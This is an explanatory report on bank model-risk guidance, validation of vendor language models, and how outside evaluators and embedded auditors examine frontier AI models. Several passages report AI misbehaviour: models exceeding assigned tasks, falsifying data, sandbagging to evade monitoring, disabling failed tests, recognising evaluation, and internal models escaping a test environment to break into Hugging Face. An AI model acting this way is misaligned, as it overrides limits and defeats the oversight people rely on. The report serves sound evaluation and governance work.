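| Use before validation | When missing data or other limits prevent validation, with other controls in place | Also when there is an urgent business need, with warnings to those affected and suitable controls |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
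| Serious flaws | No use or very tight constraints; rejection if beyond repair | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment may be warranted |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new guidance also states that it is not enforceable and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to violations of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. SR 11-7 was also officially guidance, but it had more authority. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

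According to the Federal Reserve, the quality of validation now depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is less of a change than it sounds, because separate reporting lines were also a means to an end under SR 11-7, and under SR 26-2 reviewers should still be independent enough to stay objective. JPMorgan's experience supports the principle, since its reviewers were separate but their review was weak. However, a supervisor can check an organisation chart in minutes, while judging rigour means reading the validation work. A bank that cuts corners on validation therefore now has less to fear from a supervisor who doesn't read that work carefully.

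The allowance for urgent use is riskier. A bank may have a good reason to use an unvalidated model for a while, such as a sudden market shock that makes the old one useless. But JPMorgan's traders could also have described their limit breach as an urgent business need. Under SR 26-2, a bank that uses a model before validating it should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. SR 26-2 sets no deadline for finishing the validation.

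JPMorgan's VaR model would still count as a model under the new definition, because it used statistical theory as well as arithmetic. But SR 26-2 drops the specific warning about spreadsheets and the advice to log every change to the code.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

Other countries have moved towards firmer expectations. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. It makes independent validation one of its five principles and expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for managing model risk as a whole.

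Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, published its revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. The guideline covers banks, insurers and other federally regulated financial institutions, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. A Canadian bank will therefore have to inventory and risk-rank a language model alongside its credit models, while SR 26-2 lets an American bank decide what controls to apply. The consultancy CRA calls the international approaches "increasingly divergent" in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

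### Validating a language model from a vendor

Suppose the same bank buys access to a large language model to answer customers' questions about their loans. Some of the usual steps still work. The bank can list the model, though it may have trouble finding every AI tool its staff use, including browser extensions and personal accounts. It can also rank the model by what would happen if the model gave wrong answers.

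Conceptual soundness is much harder to review. Under SR 26-2, banks should understand the design and development data of a vendor's model even when the vendor withholds its code, data or methodology. The vendor of a conventional credit model might at least describe the loans used to develop it. A language model's training data may include a large part of the public internet, and the vendor may disclose little about it. Validators then cannot tell whether the data included outdated lending rules or the questions they plan to use as a test. They also cannot fully re-run the developer's tests unless the vendor shares the questions, the scoring method and the version of the model it tested.

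Back-testing does not work for open-ended tasks because there is no single correct answer to compare with the output. A bank can check a default prediction against whether the borrower defaulted, but a customer's question about missing a payment has many good answers and many subtly misleading ones. The model may also answer the same question differently each time. Ordinary outcomes analysis still works when the task has a right answer, such as copying an income figure from a payslip.

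To test open-ended answers, the validators can ask the model each question several times and have experts grade a sample of the answers against written criteria. If the experts find no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen answers, the validators can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 1 per cent, provided the sample resembles real use and the experts recognise every error. With a million customer questions a year, a rate just under 1 per cent could still mean almost 10,000 serious errors. Comparing the model with another vendor's helps less than it would for a credit model, because both vendors' models may have learned the same mistakes from the same websites.

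Monitoring fails for a different reason, which is that the vendor can change the model after the bank has approved it. SR 11-7 called for banks to validate material changes, but a bank can only do this if it knows about them. The bank can ask the vendor to keep a fixed version available and give notice before withdrawing it. It can also run the same set of questions every day and investigate when the results shift, although this will miss any change that doesn't affect the answers to those questions.

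The bank still controls the system around the model. It decides which customer records the model can access, whether the model can only draft answers or also change an account, and when a person must approve the result. If the validators can't establish how reliable the model is, they can recommend using these controls to limit the damage it could do.

### Guidance for generative AI in banks

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance in April, said the American agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". CRA still described the request as planned on 9 July, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December.

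Some observers think the agencies acted in the wrong order. The American Banker article criticizes the agencies for removing the framework without replacing it, though it agrees that a framework built for conventional statistical models was a poor fit for language models and was slowing careful adoption. The article also predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests and challenges its generative AI.

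By June, examiners had begun asking banks during routine examinations how they use AI, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

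The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. It suggests that banks classify AI by the possible consequences of failure, how much authority they give it to act and how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments could therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents (OCC, 2026). Uses with more serious consequences may call for more independent validation.

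Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that banks may adapt how often and how independently they validate AI when a model's outputs vary or its supplier keeps updating it. The OCC framework also suggests monitoring for rare failures that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, and treating an AI agent's permissions as something an attacker could exploit. But it sets no enforceable standards, so a bank that buys a language model can still largely decide how much independent validation the model gets.

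## How outside evaluators examine a frontier AI model

A bank that buys a language model usually sees little more than the model's answers. An outside evaluator who works with the developer can see more, and can start testing before the model goes on sale. The evaluator and the developer negotiate how much access the evaluator gets, so evaluations of equally capable models can differ greatly in depth.

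METR, a research non-profit that measures how much AI models can do without human help, evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released the model in November (METR, 2026). The evaluation followed most of the usual steps, from an agreement with the developer to a published summary.

### Agreeing on the question

METR's unpaid agreement with Anthropic covered AI research and development, specifically how much of the work of building better AI the model could do. No outside team can test everything, so the two sides have to agree on the scope early, and the results apply only within it. METR's findings are not evidence about whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, although a reader who hears only that METR tested the model might assume they are.

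The evaluator also needs a claim specific enough to test, such as "With its refusals removed and eight hours to work, the model cannot take over this simulated office network," rather than "The model is no use to hackers." Some evaluators preregister their work, meaning they write down and approve the experiments, and even draft the report, before they receive the model. This makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results.

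The agreement also has to specify what access evaluators will get. AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues' January 2026 paper on access, it calls for enough technical access to assess the evaluation's subject. Where relevant, it recommends giving evaluators the developer's standing instructions to the model, details of its training, earlier test results and known weaknesses. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), evaluators should be able to as well. Like the EU's Code of Practice, though, the standard does not specify when each kind of access is necessary.

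### Running private tests

The developer usually provides the model through an API, which lets the evaluator's software send requests and receive the output. A thorough evaluation needs at least two versions of the model. A "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, indicates what an attacker could get by defeating the refusals. The evaluator uses the version with its safeguards in place to find out how hard the refusals are to defeat.

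Keeping test questions private prevents the developer from training the model on them, but questions sent through the developer's own API may not stay private unless an agreement or technology prevents the developer from seeing them. Brundage and colleagues describe an attempt by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to solve this technically, using secure hardware to protect both the model and the tests. So far it has worked only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

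In July 2026, the testing bodies of ten governments, including those of the UK, the US and the EU, published advice on running automated tests. Much of the document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators try different prompts, settings and amounts of reasoning, because a clumsy prompt can make a capable model look weak.

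Elicitation can also make a weak model look capable. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts and reports the best score. If the scores vary independently, the best will be about 59 per cent by luck alone. The network therefore advises evaluators to split the questions into three sets: two to five questions for initial exploration, roughly 70 to 80 per cent for tuning the prompts, and the rest for a final test, which nobody should look at beforehand. It calls tuning prompts and reporting results on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

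The network also tells evaluators to keep full logs and read them, especially those of failed or odd runs. A refusal, a formatting error or a faulty copy of the model may lower a score, while cheating may raise it, for example if the model finds the answers online or disables the part of a test that its code had failed. When another AI model does the grading, people should check a sample of its grades.

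This advice leaves out red teaming, tests of how models behave as agents, and studies of how much a model helps a human user. METR's main test evidence on Mythos 5.2 came from a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. That task is closer to an agent's work than to answering a set of questions. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. Until then, the shared government advice gives the most detail on tests that are least important for assessing the most worrying capabilities.

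### Checking the developer's own evidence

An evaluator can also examine the tests the developer has already run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes three ways to do this.

In replication, outside evaluators rerun the developer's tests. They rarely have time to repeat them all, so they choose results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. If a developer reports that its model fell just short of a dangerous capability, a small scoring error could change the conclusion. Replication can expose such errors and reveal that a result depends on the exact wording of a prompt. It requires a nearly identical model and complete instructions, which developers often cannot or will not provide.

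In a methodology review, reviewers check whether the tests measure what they are meant to measure. A model may score well on questions about pathogens because it knows ordinary microbiology, even if it could not help produce a weapon. Reviewers can find this flaw by reading the questions, but they have to run the testing software to find bugs in it.

Reviewers can also follow the developer's whole argument from test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough, looking for gaps such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none. The main limitation is that documents describe how safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

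Interviews can reveal some of these differences, since the people who run a safeguard often know about problems that nobody has written down. METR sent Anthropic a questionnaire and interviewed a researcher. It judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this. The first judgement rested mainly on the speedrun, which is METR's own evidence, and on what Anthropic had told METR, which depends on Anthropic's staff having been accurate and candid.

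### Correcting errors and publishing

The developer normally reads a draft before publication so that it can correct mistakes about how its systems work and point out details that would help an attacker. For Mythos 5.2, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. A reader therefore needs to know who approved the final text as well as who did the testing.

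Much of this work reaches the public through system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models, which vary in how much they disclose about outside testing. The system card for Mythos 5.2 includes METR's summary, along with METR's access, the date and the terms. In the overview in the card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic says that METR's findings were consistent with the company's own assessment of low risk from automated AI research, but that sentence alone doesn't show how thoroughly METR investigated. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that AISI tested the model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks.

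OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, also from September, includes some unfavourable outside results. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that AISI found the model sometimes took actions beyond its assigned task, including simulated attacks on software suppliers, even when the instructions made the limits explicit. Apollo Research, a non-profit that looks for deceptive behaviour, had mixed results, but found that the model falsified data much less often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers can act on findings this specific, for example by restricting the model's permissions.

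Google has also shared some internal information with outsiders. In 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire for METR's Frontier Risk Report, which METR could publish without their approval. Charnock and colleagues describe the arrangement in their September paper on embedded assessments. A report that covers several companies lets readers compare answers to the same questions, which is difficult with system cards because each developer decides what to include.

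### What model access reveals

The January paper by Charnock and colleagues divides an evaluator's access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, evaluators see only the model's outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. They can find dangerous capabilities and ways around the safeguards, and the reasoning may show whether a model failed a task or declined to try. But they can test only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

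With grey-box access, evaluators can also see some of the model's internals or fine-tune it. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Evaluators may also see log-probabilities, which score how likely each possible next piece of text is. If a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a black-box tester would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, a tester can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. However, the tester still has to know which wording to look for, and the same instructions could be worded in many ways.

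White-box access lets evaluators see and change everything inside the model, so they can trace which internal signals lead to an answer, alter those signals, and search for attacks far more efficiently than by guessing. This access matters most when a model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Mythos 5.2. An AI judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

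The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The figure also depends on the judge and on imperfect tools for reading a model's internals. Even so, someone who sees only outputs would miss any awareness that the model does not put into words. In a related finding, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when its researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. A low score from outside testers is weaker evidence of safety if the model can do this.

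As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. Developers have reason to be cautious, because log-probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's design, and a malicious evaluator could misuse a helpful-only version. Developers could reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, issuing temporary accounts and logging what evaluators do. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers could already offer grey-box access safely, along with detailed descriptions of their own tests.

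### What information and time add

An evaluator who can look inside a model may still not know how the developer trained it or how customers will use it. Charnock and colleagues identify four kinds of useful information:

- training data, which suggests what dangerous knowledge the model may have
- deployment settings, such as its tools and standing instructions
- the developer's own test methods and results
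- the design and known weaknesses of its safeguards

The developer's results are especially useful for checking elicitation. If the developer's own testers got much higher scores, the outside evaluators probably failed to bring out the model's full ability. Sometimes evaluators get only a yes-or-no assurance. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but such a statement does not let an evaluator look for mistakes in those results. More documents help only if they are accurate and complete, and an outside evaluator has few ways to find out what is missing.

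Time also limits what evaluators can do. In 2025, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's Code of Practice says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. With one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't build new tests or rerun tests that went wrong.

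A longer evaluation may delay the launch, and it also gives the developer more time to change the model while outsiders study it. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September and describe an early snapshot. The release came 47 days later, on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A short second test of the final version would show whether the earlier findings still held.

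### Government testers

AISI has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), use many of the same methods as private evaluators. Their main advantage is access to government specialists, and sometimes classified knowledge, in fields such as weapons and cyberattacks. A developer may be unable to judge whether a model's advice in these fields would work.

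The two bodies have also had unusually deep access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of the filters that screen requests and answers, along with design details, known vulnerabilities and the filters' scores, according to Charnock and colleagues. Testers can use the scores to see how close each request came to being blocked and adjust the next one. This helps them find weaknesses faster, although a real attacker without the scores would probably need more attempts to find the same ones.

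Even a well-equipped government tester can run out of time. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI had not been able to verify that the final version of the model's safeguards worked. OpenAI said other outside red teamers had confirmed that this version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber attacks. That may well be true, but AISI could not confirm it because it had tested an earlier configuration.

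### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator's access, information and time determine how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that auditors can state that confidence openly. The cost estimates are Brundage and colleagues' own, and they call them very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | Example conclusion | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
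|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs and some scores from several model versions; limited internal information | Three weeks of API testing found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Capabilities that take skill to elicit; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some model internals, safety documents, decision records, interviews across teams | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
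| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal communications | The company made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

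METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 is closest to AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as the minimum for frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The shortage of qualified auditors and secure ways to give them access is probably a bigger obstacle for large developers than money. Even spending $5 million a year on audits would use at most 1 per cent of the revenue of a company covered by the Illinois audit law.

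The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can still mislead. A developer may control its public chatbot well while its staff use a less restricted version with broader permissions. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may carry them out in small steps when it works as an agent. The public product may also be secure while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, are poorly protected. Anyone who stole them could run the model without most of its safeguards.

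### Working inside the developer

Embedded assessments address some of these gaps. Outside evaluators work within the company, usually in its offices, with access similar to that of employees doing comparable safety work. They can test live systems, question the people who run them and follow up when an answer doesn't fit the evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend the practice in a September paper and argue that it can also be more secure than remote access, since evaluators can use company computers and leave sensitive material in the building.

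METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Some would have been very hard to find without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so API testing could easily have missed them. In that time, one person could examine only part of the monitoring system.

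The second took place at OpenAI in July and August, after internal models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, planned to spend two days on site investigating the models' behaviour. They spent six days there, because OpenAI agreed to further visits so they could clear up questions and address limitations in earlier drafts of their report. They also obtained a fuller set of transcripts than OpenAI had first provided.

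The evaluators still had much less access than an employee would. They could not query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Being on site helped them ask better questions, but they still depended on what OpenAI chose to share.

After these pilots, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support for the approach.

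Ongoing access would fix a major limitation of both pilots, whose findings may be out of date within months because developers constantly change their internal systems. It would also let evaluators check whether repairs work. To keep long-stay evaluators independent, Charnock and colleagues suggest that other staff at the evaluation organisation periodically review their findings. The few organisations able to do this work may have to take staff away from testing models before release.

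## Who chooses and pays the validator, and who controls the report

Even evaluators with desks inside a developer work on terms the developer has accepted. Those terms determine who selects the evaluator, who pays, who sets the scope, who may publish, who may redact and who may end the work. An evaluator can have some of these powers without the others. METR took no payment for evaluating Mythos 5.2 and approved the final text of its summary, but it could do the work only because Anthropic gave it the model.

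### Six powers over an evaluation

The choice of evaluator can distort a result even if everyone is honest. Suppose five evaluators would estimate the chance of a serious failure at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 per cent. If the developer hires the one with the lowest estimate, the public reads 1 per cent, although the five estimates average 4 per cent.

A paid evaluator has a reason to want repeat business. The Illinois audit law bars fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still decline to rehire an auditor whose report it disliked. An unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's permission.

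Whoever sets the scope of the testing can make an accurate report misleading, for example by limiting the tests to the public chatbot when the developer's own staff use a less restricted version.

If developers control publication, readers see a biased sample. Suppose developers commission 20 reviews and half find serious problems. If the developers publish all ten favourable reports and only two of the others, one in six published reports describes a serious problem, compared with half of all the reviews. Redaction also filters what readers see, but within a single report, where it may remove the evidence for a conclusion and leave the conclusion.

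In the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any participating company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. Even if no company withdraws, an evaluator in that position has an incentive to raise alarming findings late or gently. Developers can also avoid bad news by not starting an evaluation. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer with sole discretion over reviews may commission them when it expects a good result.

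### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on how factory auditors are selected and paid, working with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. The plants in the study chose and paid private audit firms, which were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure pollutants in the air and waste water.

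The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. So some auditors were probably skipping some readings.

This happened despite several safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and new certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

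The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
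- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees an audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the old rules, which let the researchers compare the two groups. Under the old rules, about 56 per cent of the repeat readings were within the legal limit, but auditors reported that about 84 per cent were. Auditors falsely reported compliance in roughly 29 per cent of cases. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance were about 80 per cent less common, at roughly 5 per cent of readings.

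The readings for airborne particles suggest how auditors under the old rules had been cheating. The auditors reported only 7 per cent of plants above the limit, but on repeat visits 59 per cent were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned them and the pool paid them.

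About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The drop in water pollution was clear, but the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

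The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Part of the average reduction in pollution also comes from comparison with a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the average reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. But they had reasons to think those readings were genuine, including the plants' records of past violations.

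The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests this change had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise it separately. They argue that each change depends on the others. Even if a pool paid the fee, plants could still choose a lenient auditor unless auditors were assigned at random, and a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat visits.

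### How far the result applies to AI

Like the Gujarat plants, AI developers usually choose their own evaluators and pay the fee if there is one. The experiment is good evidence that this arrangement can corrupt reports and that changing it can help, but several differences between the two settings make the same change harder to carry out in AI.

The first difference is what a second team can check. The colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, so a large gap between readings pointed to a false report. A second AI evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first's tests on the same version of the model, but two honest teams may get different scores if one is better at drawing out the model's abilities. Rewarding evaluators for agreeing could also discourage them from finding something new. The test logs would be easier to check, since a second team could at least confirm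 that the tests took place and that the reported scores match the records.

Random assignment also requires enough auditors to draw from. Gujarat had enough, with 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model in depth. Some of these specialise in a single risk, so a random draw might send a biology specialist to examine a monitoring system.

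Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants. In the year before the study, it had cited about a quarter of them and cut off the utilities of about one in ten. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to respond to honest reports only if high readings would cost them more than cleaning up. An honest report on an AI model may have less effect, because most of the American rules attach no penalty to a bad test result.

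Finally, the Gujarat auditors were inventing numbers. With AI evaluators, the greater concern is developers' control over what evaluators can examine and publish, and the experiment did not test any changes to that control.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that every frontier company, not just Anthropic, host embedded evaluators. These evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. He called on governments to require this of other companies and cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent.

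Bank supervisors have much more power than Amodei's proposed evaluators, who could only investigate and report. Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, said that examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, restrict its growth or, in extreme cases, close it. She argued that the evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company picks them, controls what they see and may ignore their conclusions. CNBC reported her comments, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised that report in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026).

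In the same report, Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, agreed that evaluators have no veto. But he said they can force a company to make an informed decision by documenting risks its own staff missed. That is useful, though the company could still release a model it knows is dangerous.

Two critics interviewed by Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* predict that evaluators who work inside an AI company every day will come to see it as its employees do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

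Chiodo's own account of what auditors need makes this problem hard to avoid. He says a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Working in the same building is probably the easiest way to get that access.

The Gujarat results don't settle the question. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Their experiment showed that incentives can make auditors more honest, but those auditors were supposed to spend about three days a year at each plant. Bank supervision is a closer comparison, and Hill acknowledges that critics have often accused supervisors of being too close to banks, even though the supervisors did not need the banks' permission to be there.

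Charnock and colleagues propose safeguards against some of these risks, although they don't address Chiodo or Edwards directly. Besides having colleagues outside the company review the embedded team's findings, they recommend:

- detailed public reports at least every quarter
- a right to any information the evaluators ask for, unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing
- a route for taking serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body
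- a public response from the developer to each set of recommendations

Outside colleagues can notice when an embedded evaluator has become too trusting, but their organisation also wants to keep its access. A way to report concerns to a government body would help more with that problem, provided the developer could not end the arrangement in retaliation.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators lets them check one another's conclusions, but it also makes each one easier to replace, and Anthropic still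 chooses them. According to the CNBC report, critics have alleged that evaluators Anthropic suggested have conflicts of interest.

METR has so far been willing to criticise Anthropic. In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. But METR reached that conclusion before its staff had employee-like access, so it is weak evidence of how they will judge Anthropic after a year or two in its offices.

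### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

According to Krywko, Amodei's terms let Anthropic redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to withhold information defeats the purpose. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

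On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. In a separate review that month, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

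Control over the assessment was therefore split. METR published an uncomfortable conclusion and told readers that much of the best evidence was missing, while Anthropic decided which evidence they could see. Readers have to trust METR's estimate, because they can't check whether the hidden data support a doubling or something smaller. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of what speeds up AI research would help less careful developers. But those details would help Anthropic's commercial rivals just as much, so the redactions also served its business interests, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

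Redaction can be more or less transparent. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions and explained each in a footnote. METR, which had seen the hidden text, judged that publishing it would harm Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also suggested a more accurate label for one redaction. Readers therefore knew where text was missing and whether an outsider thought it mattered.

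The terms for the Frontier Risk Report were looser. Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that some interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without any note in the report, so readers cannot tell how much is missing.

The November assessment was more open than this about its gaps, but the gaps were more serious. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators state whether redactions are material to a report's conclusions. This lets readers discount a conclusion but not check it. A government tester who could read both the redacted and unredacted versions might check METR's assessment as METR checked Anthropic's report in March, by confirming that the hidden evidence supports the conclusion and that each redaction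 is necessary.

### The accord's missing rules for auditors

The White House Accord commits six companies to outside assessment of their controls, but it doesn't define a qualified assessor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that it also doesn't specify what independence requires or how companies should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and one might hire the firm that helped design the controls under review. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality reviews, with accreditation where appropriate.

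Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would also keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Undercutting seems to be a real danger, since plants in Gujarat could buy an audit for less than it cost to do one properly.

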